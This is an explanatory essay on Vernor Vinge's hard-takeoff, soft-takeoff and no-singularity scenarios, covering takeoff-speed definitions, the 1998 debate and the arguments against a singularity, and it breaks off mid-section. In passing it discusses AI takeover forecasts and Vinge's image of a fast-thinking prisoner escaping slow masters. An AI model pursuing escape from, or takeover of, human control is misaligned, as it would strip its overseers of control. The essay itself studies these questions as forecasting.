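# Hard takeoff, soft takeoff or no singularity: Vinge's three scenarios for planning

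## Vinge's three scenarios and what the words mean

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and science fiction novelist who gave the word "singularity" its present meaning in discussions of artificial intelligence. From the 1980s on, he argued that people would soon create minds more intelligent than their own. *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message he sent to an email list that September, lists three possible outcomes "for planning purposes". The singularity may not happen, or may happen without anyone being able to recognise it. It may come as a "hard takeoff", a very short and abrupt transition from the human world to one with superhuman minds in it. Or it may come as a "soft takeoff", the same transition over a much longer time. People who argue about AI in 2026 still speak of hard and soft takeoffs, but they often mean different durations than Vinge did.

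### What Vinge meant by the singularity

Vinge's best-known account is *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay he wrote for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted the creation of "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and named four ways to get there. Computers might become intelligent in their own right. Large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman, a route he called intelligence amplification (IA). Or biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself.

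Vinge expected such a mind to speed up progress, and it could then work on an even better mind over a shorter time. He compared this with evolution. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can test one in their heads, which is thousands of times faster for many problems. He thought machines that ran such tests even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

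Vinge did not originate the word "singularity" or the idea of runaway machine improvement. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge took this as a remark about ordinary technical progress, whereas he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He found the idea of runaway improvement in the work of I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge agreed but thought Good had failed to pursue the worrying implication that such a machine would be no more a human tool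 than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising it for thirty years, he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. About halfway through his thirty years, he told Norwescon, a science fiction convention, that things were "on track". He was less exact in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995) for the magazine *Wired*, where he said fifty years would be enough either for the singularity to happen or, probably, for people to learn in detail why it can't.

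In the same interview he called his vision "very narrow", and then said that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable", which is not a narrow thing to say. By 1998 he had cut the idea down to two claims:

- Superhuman intelligence is "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress goes on for another few years.
- Its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

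Neither claim is about speed. In his replies to critics that year, Vinge wrote that the near-vertical rise many people associate with the word "singularity" is "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Singularities can therefore be classified by speed, and a soft takeoff is not a contradiction in terms.

A technological singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite, though the word suggests it. In mathematics, the kind of singularity people usually picture is a quantity that approaches infinity at a definite moment. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in a finite time, however steep it looks, because its doublings all take equally long. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses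 "singular" in the strict mathematical sense. He shows that AI progress cannot be singular unless the time for one trip round the self-improvement loop falls rapidly towards zero, and he describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but still doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

Vinge used "singularity" more loosely than Ord. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described it by analogy to mathematics, as a place "where some regularity property is lost", and to physics, as a place where the rules change profoundly. So a proof that AI growth cannot be singular in Ord's sense would not rule out Vinge's singularity.

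### The message of September 1998

The three outcomes came out of an argument that the economist Robin Hanson organised. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) complained that thousands of conversations about the singularity had wandered so widely that they rarely examined any one point for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, including Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson and Good himself. Thirteen of the 34 commented, but Minsky, Dyson and Good did not. Vinge answered the comments one by one, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could continue the argument with him on Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of radical technology.

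In an early attempt to clarify Vinge's claim, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity* on 7 September that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI may well appear at some point in the next billion years and that its world is hard to imagine now. In Hanson's account, Vinge's radical addition was to claim that it would arrive within the next few decades and that the transformation would take only a few years after that. Vinge did allow for a slower transition. Hanson thought this showed that Vinge was reasonable, but that it did not substitute for an argument that the fast transition was likely.

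Vinge's message, dated 15 September, came a week later, and Hanson forwarded it to the list the next day. After the two claims and the three outcomes, Vinge listed the four mechanisms from 1993 and added notes on speed to two of them. He wrote that AI had a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". He also wrote that IA might develop slowly and then explosively, and that it might take people by surprise by emerging from seemingly unrelated research.

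He then added two routes that had impressed him since. One was fine-grained distributed systems, meaning vast numbers of small networked processors embedded in ordinary objects. The other was Metaman, the name Gregory Stock (Vinge wrote "Stockman") gave to humanity and its machines as a single superorganism. Vinge expected a "gentle" takeoff by this route. He thought that uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, would in its most conservative form give only "weak superhumanity", a human-grade mind running faster. In 1993 he had explained why he thought this a lesser kind of superhumanity by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

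At the end he ranked the possibilities from most to least probable. He called betting "really foolish now" and stamped the ranking with the time, down to the second:

1. A very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution.
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. IA, tied with the next entry.
4. Metaman.
5. An ellipsis, and nothing more.

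Vinge probably thought a hard takeoff the most likely of the three outcomes, since he wrote elsewhere in the debate that he expected a superfast transition. The ranking alone doesn't establish this, because most of its entries are particular routes and it gives no probabilities. Suppose (these figures are invented) that the top entry gets 30 per cent, the second 25, IA and Metaman 20 each, and everything else 5. If IA and Metaman both led to soft takeoffs, a soft takeoff would be the most likely outcome at 40 per cent, even with a hard one at the top of the list. Vinge's own description of IA doesn't place it wholly under either hard or soft takeoff. The ranking also doesn't name stand-alone AI, the route he had just described as prone to a hard takeoff and the one at the centre of the debate in 2026.

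In later remarks, Vinge linked the speed of a takeoff even less closely to its route. In *time will tell*, an interview with Marshall, he listed five trajectories. He thought the Internet trajectory was a plausible soft takeoff and said the others might be hard or soft, perhaps depending on whether a military arms race was under way. His view of the null scenario changed little. According to *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a talk Vinge gave on that subject, he began by saying that a singularity within a few decades was still the most likely outcome.

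Hanson replied to the 1998 message within the hour. He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a concept specific enough to focus a discussion, but now took him to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge also had strong opinions about how soon and how fast this would happen, but they were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was more sympathetic to Vinge, had already made a similar criticism. In a passage that Hanson (1998) quoted on 11 September in *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Vinge's paradigm correct but too abstract and wanted a specific model whose assumptions people could challenge.

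This complaint is fair if the scenarios are treated as a theory. The three outcomes cover almost anything that could happen, so hardly any event could refute them. The clause about a singularity that nobody can recognise makes them even harder to refute, since it lets someone claim one that left no trace. Vinge recalled a man in the audience at a 1982 AI conference who thought the Metaman version had happened centuries ago. Vinge seems to have grown wary of such claims. He told Marshall that a real singularity would be "strikingly evident", and that a long-term rise in claims of an "Invisible Singularity" would probably be a defensive measure by enthusiasts faced with no singularity.

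Vinge offered a way of sorting outcomes, and it does not have to predict which one will come. It has to leave little out, and its classes have to call for different preparations. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, admitted that scenarios do not cover every surprise, but he hoped they would leave people more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision of the future". Some opinions he attached to the scheme can be tested, such as the range of 2005 to 2030 or the guess that complexity would defeat software. Hanson had already challenged one of his opinions. In his post of 7 September, he reduced Vinge's case for rapid change to the claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and raised two objections from economic history.

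I think what Hanson had most reason to resent was the slide from one to the other.

In 1993 Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Five years later, when questioned, he held to two mild claims and said the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted".

### How short is hard, and how long is soft?

Vinge gave no durations in the 1998 message. During the same debate, Hanson quoted a usage in which a soft takeoff took "about a century". By 2005, Vinge said that a soft takeoff takes years and that people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. He said a hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" (a little over four days) and comes without obvious precursors. Length and warning are separate criteria, and he did not say how to classify a three-day takeoff that had obvious precursors.

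Other writers divided takeoff speeds differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The LessWrong Wiki entry *AI takeoff*, from a forum where people discuss AI risk, has only two categories, and it counts a takeoff as "hard" if it takes anywhere from minutes to months.

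The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic growth instead of elapsed time. He did so in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds", with which he took over what Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls "the gradualist torch". By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. This is slow only in relative terms, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year a doubling takes more than 23 years.

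By 2026, people call a takeoff "fast" whether it lasts a year, months or days. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the word only for "days or even hours". Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says that in most of Vinge's stories AI becomes godlike "nearly instantaneously" after passing some threshold, and that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across centres on that sort of event. The preface to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) uses "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" as names for the process that creates a singularity, which leaves no term for a soft one.

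The last column of the table applies each usage to a passage of eight months.

| Usage | Soft or slow | Hard or fast | Eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's quotation, 1998 | about a century | no figure | far too short for soft |
| Vinge, 2005 | years | perhaps under 100 hours | between the two |
| Bostrom, 2014 | decades or centuries | minutes, hours or days | moderate |
| Christiano, 2018 | world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | the one-year doubling comes first | depends on the economy |
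| LessWrong Wiki | years or decades | minutes, days or months | hard |
| CeSIA | gradual improvement | days or even hours | not fast |
| Debate of 2026 | no agreed figure | a year, months or days | depends on the speaker |

Suppose an AI system matches the best human researchers on 1 January and is far beyond all of them by 1 September. By the LessWrong definition, this is a hard takeoff whatever else happens in the world. By Christiano's test, which depends on economic growth, it may well be soft. The takeoff was slow if weaker AI systems had already pushed the world economy through a four-year doubling and the first one-year doubling came only after September. It was fast if the economy had been growing at 3 per cent a year until January and then doubled within a year.

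The endpoints cause as much confusion as the durations. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) to superintelligence, and calls both terms "very slippery". She prefers to measure progress in physical technology: how many years of progress at the old human pace fields such as batteries and spacecraft will make in each calendar year, once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. If a system went from AGI to superintelligence in a week but factories took a decade to show the effects, the takeoff would be hard by the classic measure and soft by Cotra's. Vinge's 2005 figures are a workable default, provided that anyone who means a takeoff longer than a few days and shorter than a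 few years states its length and its start and end points.

### Speed, date and result

How long a takeoff lasts is a different question from when it begins. Hanson separated the two in 1998, giving a few decades until superhuman AI and a few years for the transformation afterwards. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI today combine a very early date for AGI with a very slow transformation of the real world. It is just as coherent to expect little change until 2090 and then a complete transformation within an afternoon.

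Readers of news forecasts can easily confuse the wait before a takeoff with the length of the takeoff. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months. Those months are counted from the day he spoke and do not give the length of a takeoff. A takeover, in which AIs seize control, is also a different event from a takeoff, in which their abilities climb.

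Whether the result is good is a third question, which the definitions leave open. Vinge wanted a soft takeoff and thought it would be "ever so much safer". In a 2008 conversation with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he explained that if the transition takes years, what people do in that time could affect how it turns out. But people can use those years badly, so a soft takeoff doesn't end well by definition. In 1993 Vinge feared that IA, the route he found most attractive, would create "a rather sinister elite" of enhanced individuals who still carried millions of years of evolved hostility, and he thought a mind built from scratch might turn out much more benign. The null scenario is no safer by definition either, because Vinge counted a large nuclear war among the things that could stop the singularity.

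## The case for no singularity

The no-singularity scenario could come about in at least five ways. Software might fail to keep up with hardware, a catastrophe might come first, AI might spread no faster than earlier technologies did, people might decide to stop building it, or the singularity might happen without anyone noticing. These need separate arguments because evidence against one often has no bearing on the others. Vinge worked out the software version in the most detail, but it has held up the least well since he wrote it.

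### Software fails to keep up

Vinge first described this failure in his NASA essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He reported that experts at an August 1992 workshop disagreed about how far computers lagged behind the brain. Some thought the largest machines were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, and Vinge reckoned that the gap might then be a factor of ten billion. If so, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that increasingly complex chips required. People would own some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up".

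In April 2005, speaking to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge put the idea as a formula. He called it "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. By Murphy's counterpoint, the greatest effectiveness that software can reach, E, grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness, H:

E = k × log₁₀ H

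If k is 1, 10⁶ units of hardware allow a software effectiveness of 6, and 10⁹ units allow 9. This thousandfold increase in hardware raises effectiveness by half, and the next raises it by only a third, to 12. If hardware doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in about five years, so software effectiveness grows linearly, by one unit about every five years.

A straight line still rises, so the formula alone doesn't stop progress. The stop comes from customers, as Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, explained to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking. He described an "Age of Failed Dreams" that develops roughly like this:

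1. People go on writing software by ordinary engineering, and projects meant to exploit the new hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Some fail so badly that their owners can only walk away.
2. Large automation projects fail too. Human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point.
3. Buyers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails although no physical barrier may be in sight.
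4. Materials research stagnates, partly because researchers no longer get new generations of computers to do it with.
5. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage stalls last. People end up with superb entertainment and huge databases, but without the software to exploit them. Strong AI never arrives.

In Vinge's scenario without a singularity, poor software weakens the market for hardware, and the lack of better hardware then holds back the research that might have improved both. This is the reverse of Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking what had happened to the singularity.

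One consolation Vinge saw in slower progress was that people might begin to catch up with what they already know. He blamed their failure to keep up for what he called Edelson's law, after Steve Edelson. In the 2007 wording, the number of important insights that nobody is making grows exponentially with time. To simplify, suppose each invention combines two known facts. A thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and two thousand make 1,999,000, so doubling what is known roughly quadruples the pairs that somebody ought to examine. Vinge doubted that people would ever catch up with biology's databases, and he answered "Yeah, right" to the idea that programmers would use a slowdown to rewrite a century of bad software.

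This account is out of date. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and they have proved famous open theorems. Vinge partly foresaw how developers would get around the obstacle. In the USENIX talk, he listed a shift in programming towards training or teaching among the signs of an approaching singularity, and he thought hardware might finally be powerful enough for neural networks to fulfil their promise. Developers trained today's AI systems this way instead of writing out their abilities line by line. Once machines can do the reading, the large stock of unmade inventions described by Edelson's law also becomes a reason to expect rapid gains.

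The logarithmic relationship has held up better than the conclusion Vinge drew from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (Altman, in *Three Observations*). This is nearly Murphy's counterpoint, yet Altman called the economic growth ahead "astonishing". His reasons are his other two observations, listed in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the last.

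Suppose the effective resources that a fixed budget buys grew tenfold every year, which stretches Altman's figure because his is for using AI, not training it. The formula would then yield one unit of effectiveness a year instead of one every five years. If the step from 8 to 9 is worth much more than the step from 7 to 8, customers will keep paying for it. Altman sells AI and has every reason to believe this, but Vinge's chain requires customers to give up, whereas the current worry is that there won't be enough computing power to meet demand. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who generally expects fast progress, acknowledges that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow it more than he expects. Progress could also stall if AI research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up. Neither possibility depends on Vinge's reason, which was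 that programmers would be unable to cope with complexity.

### Catastrophe comes first

In both 2005 talks and in his 2007 notes, Vinge called the singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. Brand's summary of the 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation leaves out that qualification, so Vinge seems to make a claim he didn't commit himself to, that a singularity is more likely than any other outcome, including disasters.

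At USENIX, Vinge described one such disaster under the title "The Machines Stop". Semiconductors are in almost everything and many of them are alike, so a single cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, might disable them together. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors. He thought these hobbyists might save civilisation, though not a large number of lives.

In the 2007 talk, Vinge looked much further ahead. He graphed technological power against population over about 50,000 years on either side of the present, and sketched three futures that might follow the Age of Failed Dreams.

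In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into the nuclear stand-off of mutually assured destruction, or MAD. One "bad afternoon" of nuclear war sends the survivors back to the Stone Age, and they dwindle to extinction. Vinge concluded that avoiding such disasters should come first in long-term thinking. He thought people worried so much about nuclear terrorism that they had forgotten how narrowly they survived the years from 1970 to 1990.

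In "The Golden Age", the hopeful version, population settles at about 3 billion, education spreads, and people have thousands of years to work through the backlog of missed insights described by Edelson's law. Here Vinge recommended research into longer healthy lives, since someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal reason to care what happens then.

He found "The Wheel of Time" much more plausible. In this scenario, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, and its most useful people are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools. Nobody knows how deep or how long such falls would be, because humanity has only one history to learn from. Vinge therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements off the Earth. As a first step, he wanted launch costs to fall at least tenfold from the $5,000 to $10,000 per kilogram of the time.

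Progress in AI does not rule out this route to the null scenario, because a large enough war would stop even a successful AI programme. However, progress does shorten the time in which a catastrophe could happen first. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster is 0.5 per cent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The risk is then about 22 per cent over fifty years, but about 2.5 per cent over five. Anyone who expects superhuman AI soon should give this route less weight than Vinge did, unless they think the race to build AI makes war more likely.

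A catastrophe may also just delay the singularity. In Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario, each recovery brings another chance to build thinking machines. Even in his Golden Age scenario, Vinge thought it reasonable that humanity would become "something greater" by the end, 20,000 or 50,000 years from now.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most influential recent case against a singularity, and it does not depend on a technical failure or a disaster. They class AI with electricity and the internet as a transformative but still "normal" technology, and they expect its large effects to take decades. They reject a fast takeoff and regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Many readers took "normal" to mean dull, so Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding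 AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

They separate invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, in which people decide to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) added the slowest stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. He gave the example of factory owners who first replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the gears and belts, and gained little. They took 40 years to see that electricity could carry power anywhere on the floor, so the factory could be laid out around the assembly line. New training and labour laws accompanied this change.

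Narayanan thinks this last stage has not really begun for AI, even in software engineering. He estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of that work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and being accountable for it. So if AI makes coding ten times faster, a 30-day project goes from 10 days of coding to one and still takes 21 days in total, and even instant coding would only reduce that to 20.

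He also separates reliability from ability. An AI agent that scores 70 per cent may do the same 70 per cent of tasks correctly every time, so a business can hand those tasks over. Or it may fail unpredictably on three tries in ten at any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

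Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, made an older and blunter version of the argument in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), where he denied that technology had been accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. He had watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it".

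This argument fails against Vinge because his case rests on what a superhuman mind would do, and a slow twentieth century is little evidence of that. A reader made much the same point under the article in 2009, commenting that past acceleration is supporting evidence for a singularity but not a necessary condition. Nordmann's medical example is better. A "lab on a chip" can take far more measurements from a drop of blood, but doctors already have more data than they can use, and more measurements will achieve little until several other sciences catch up. Narayanan makes the same kind of argument about superintelligence and disease, where the slow part is a clinical trial that may need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

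Recursive self-improvement is the main challenge to this view, and Narayanan's position on it has shifted. In 2025, the publisher O'Reilly quoted him as saying that it would be no exception to the usual pattern of slow diffusion. By July 2026, he was saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, giving recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think organisations will set the pace of social change.

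The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagrees. It expects recursive self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, leading to systems so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do become "moot" (AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). The disagreement therefore depends on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they asked leading agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers flatly rejected the resulting papers. Narayanan had argued in July that AI does well where a computer can check the answer, and that large language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great feats of human scientific creativity.

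That last judgement looks weaker now than when it was made. Narayanan would expect AI to do best at theorems, because a computer can check a proof. But finding the proof is harder than checking it, and for a famous open problem it usually takes the kind of surprising connection he had in mind. His point about institutions is stronger, because it would hold even for a brilliant machine. It applies best in hospitals, courts and factories, and least well inside an AI laboratory, where developers can adopt their own tools without waiting for a regulator or a patient.

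Slow adoption elsewhere can't settle the dispute. Lee Vinsel, who writes about the history of technology, finds that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). But the *AI 2027* side would expect much the same at this stage. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two camps wrote together, the *AI 2027* side predicts continuous progress that speeds up sharply only around the time AIs automate AI research. Alexander uses "diffusion gap" to mean the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He thinks the gap could be short, though he keeps some probability on very late dates, partly because people he respects take the normal-technology view.

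It is also unclear whether "normal technology" belongs under the null scenario. Vinge's two claims don't require a fast economy, so he could call it a soft takeoff if machines surpassed every scientist but the effects took thirty years to reach factories. Narayanan hopes for "co-superintelligence", in which people with AI tools stay ahead of AI acting alone. This sounds much like intelligence amplification, one of Vinge's routes to the singularity. If anything keeps "normal technology" in the null scenario, it is Narayanan's insistence that people go on understanding the results. He expects new jobs for people who extract human understanding from what AI agents find. If they succeed, progress does not become harder to understand, and Vinge's second claim fails however clever the machines are.

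### People stop it

Vinge gave this possibility almost no chance. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote in 1993. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else makes it first. He thought this would hold even if every government were in deadly fear of the result. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he called human intervention "a weaker and weaker constraint" on technology. In his September 2005 talk, he said there were very good arguments that bans on research are futile, and he assumed that nobody could ban secret military work.

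Vinge's reasoning depends on what a country gets by building alone. In an invented example, two countries each score 3 if both stop and 1 if both build, while a country that builds alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Building is then the better choice whatever the other country does, and Vinge is right. But if a lone builder expects to lose control of its machine and scores only 2, each country prefers to stop, provided it trusts the other to stop as well. Otherwise it builds, because 1 is better than 0. Fear of losing control can therefore support a halt, but only if each country can check that the other has stopped.

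Kapoor and colleagues describe two groups that might slow AI down. Some of the industry's strongest critics want to slow the improvement of AI itself. Others want to protect existing professions and institutions by limiting AI's use, for example by resisting self-driving cars or banning AI legal advice. The second group could succeed completely without producing the no-singularity scenario, because AI could still become superhuman even if hospitals and courts were not allowed to use it.

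A deliberate halt remains possible in 2026, but it would have to hold across rival countries for a long time. Narayanan noted in July that many companies have said they are racing towards recursive self-improvement. Falling costs would also make a ban harder to enforce every year. If the cost of building a given system fell as fast as Altman says the cost of using one does, a project that costs a billion dollars today would cost a million in three years, and far more people could attempt it in secret.

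### It happens and nobody notices

A man in the audience at the 1982 conference remarked that the Metaman singularity had happened centuries earlier. Damien Sullivan turned the idea into an argument on the Extropians email list in September 1998, under the heading "Singularity: been there, done that".

Sullivan proposed firms and markets as candidates for superhuman intelligence. Literacy, enforceable contracts, property and prices let strangers combine into organisations that take on projects no single person could grasp. He had heard that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, or even Microsoft Excel. Such organisations form and dissolve as needed. One "crystallized out of the Great Market" to send people to the Moon, and disbanded when it became too expensive to maintain. Sullivan granted that a chief executive has only a human mind, but one that bases decisions on more prior thinking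 than any human mind could do. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity has already happened or is happening now. He thought linking brains directly would transform life for individuals but change little at the level of the firm.

Narayanan used a similar comparison in 2026. He said that modern people would seem superintelligent to a visitor from the ancient past, and that the difference would come from learning and tools, because human biology has not improved.

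Both are right that organisations and tools achieve more than a lone human can. But a firm's thinking is still done by ordinary human brains at human speed. Somebody also understands each part of a 747 and could teach it to the ancient visitor, whereas a flatworm could never understand opera, to borrow Vinge's 2007 comparison.

Mike Lorrey proposed on the same list that a singularity is a horizon, the limit of what a given person can imagine of the future. As people approach it, their intelligence grows and they see further, so the horizon moves back. "It will NEVER be reached," he wrote. He thought that some people alive in 1998 must already find Internet culture superhumanly incomprehensible. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, replied sarcastically that this was no doubt why they used awe-struck terms like "geek" and "nerd".

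Vinge took Lorrey more seriously. He agreed that someone who became more than human would be right to see a horizon, and he liked the implication that change continues. But he kept the word "singularity", partly because of the size of the change he expected. Human minds have been flexible enough to absorb every technical change so far, but he expected the coming one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", and a human.

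His other reason concerned identity, since talk of a horizon implies that the same person walks towards it and is still there afterwards. Vinge compared the change to an embryo of four cells becoming a child, and thought it too great for the child to be described as an enhanced embryo. He was also thinking of distributed computer systems, whose component processes are constantly changing. If some of those processes had human-level minds or better, he thought, the notion of a lasting self would become very strange, and it would be hard to say that "we" had simply moved along to better things.

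Another difficulty with Lorrey's picture is that the horizon recedes only for people whose minds improve, so anyone who stays the same will see others cross it.

The idea of an unnoticed singularity is as hard to refute in 2026 as it was in 1998, and some thresholds do seem to pass unnoticed. Narayanan agrees with people who say AGI is already here, in the limited sense that present models could eventually transform the economy without further improvement, but nobody can name the day that became true. Vinge's singularity ought to be harder to miss, because people would keep encountering results, such as proofs or machine designs, that worked but that no human could be taught to understand.

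## The case for a hard takeoff

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might transform the world in a single afternoon. He told Orban in 2008 that most of his friends who discussed the singularity found this "terribly unlikely", and that the prospect scared him. He argued mainly by analogy, comparing the change with natural selection, the first humans and a computer worm. None of these comparisons fully supports a takeoff within hours. Yudkowsky later added arguments about hardware and brains that rely less on analogy.

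### Faster simulation

Vinge's basic reason for expecting a fast takeoff was that human thought had already outpaced natural selection. In 1998 he suggested that machines able to run simulations faster than brains might bring another such jump, which would look almost vertical to people.

Hanson raised two objections from economic history to this step from faster processors to faster progress. Progress accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years before about 1900, although brains ran no faster at the end. Over the next century, computers became vastly faster while progress hardly sped up. Hal Finney, another member of the email list, replied that computers might still be contributing too little thought to matter, which is a reasonable answer to the second objection. The earlier acceleration shows only that progress can speed up without faster processors, whereas Vinge's argument depends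 on faster processors being sufficient to speed it up.

Faster thinking is enough for rapid progress only where thinking is the slow part of the work. A chess program can play a million games against itself overnight because its programmers know the rules exactly. Nobody understands the human body that well, so a fast thinker with a new drug would still have to test it on patients and wait for the results.

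Speed alone could still be alarming. In 1993 Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves as prisoners in their own homes, with masters who thought a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, so an escape that took ten years to work out would come about five minutes into the imprisonment. Such a prisoner has only the weak superhumanity of an uploaded mind, and Vinge expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks outside would be about 38,000 years inside. By "strong superhumanity" he meant more than faster thinking, though he found it hard to say what. The argument from simulation supports the weak kind at best.

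### Humans among the animals

Vinge based his case for the strong kind on the rise of palaeolithic hunters within the animal kingdom. Natural selection takes many generations to adapt a predator to its prey, but a band of humans could work out a new way of hunting far sooner. Vinge told Orban that humans must have looked "preternaturally" fast to the animals around them.

A rough calculation shows how this comparison can lead to a takeoff of hours. Vinge had said that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. If superhuman minds had even a thousandfold advantage over humans, they would make ten years of human progress in about 88 hours. But their advantage over humans may not be as large as ours over natural selection, and with a tenfold advantage the same progress would take a year.

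The precedent is also incomplete, because it concerns only how quickly humans changed the world once they existed. A hard takeoff requires the new intelligence to emerge quickly too, whereas humans evolved slowly enough that anyone watching would have had plenty of warning. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, put the growth of hominid brains at a factor of five over around five million years.

Vinge later came to prefer another precedent. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, suggested that what was happening might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. The explosion took millions of years, and he thought the coming era might see as much variety and change "in decades". This precedent gives much less support to a transition of hours, although he was describing a whole era and could still have expected it to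 start suddenly.

### The Slammer worm

In a 2008 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, Vinge also based the possibility of a hard takeoff on "the known potential of rapid malcode", meaning malicious software that spreads by itself. His example was the Slammer worm, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003.

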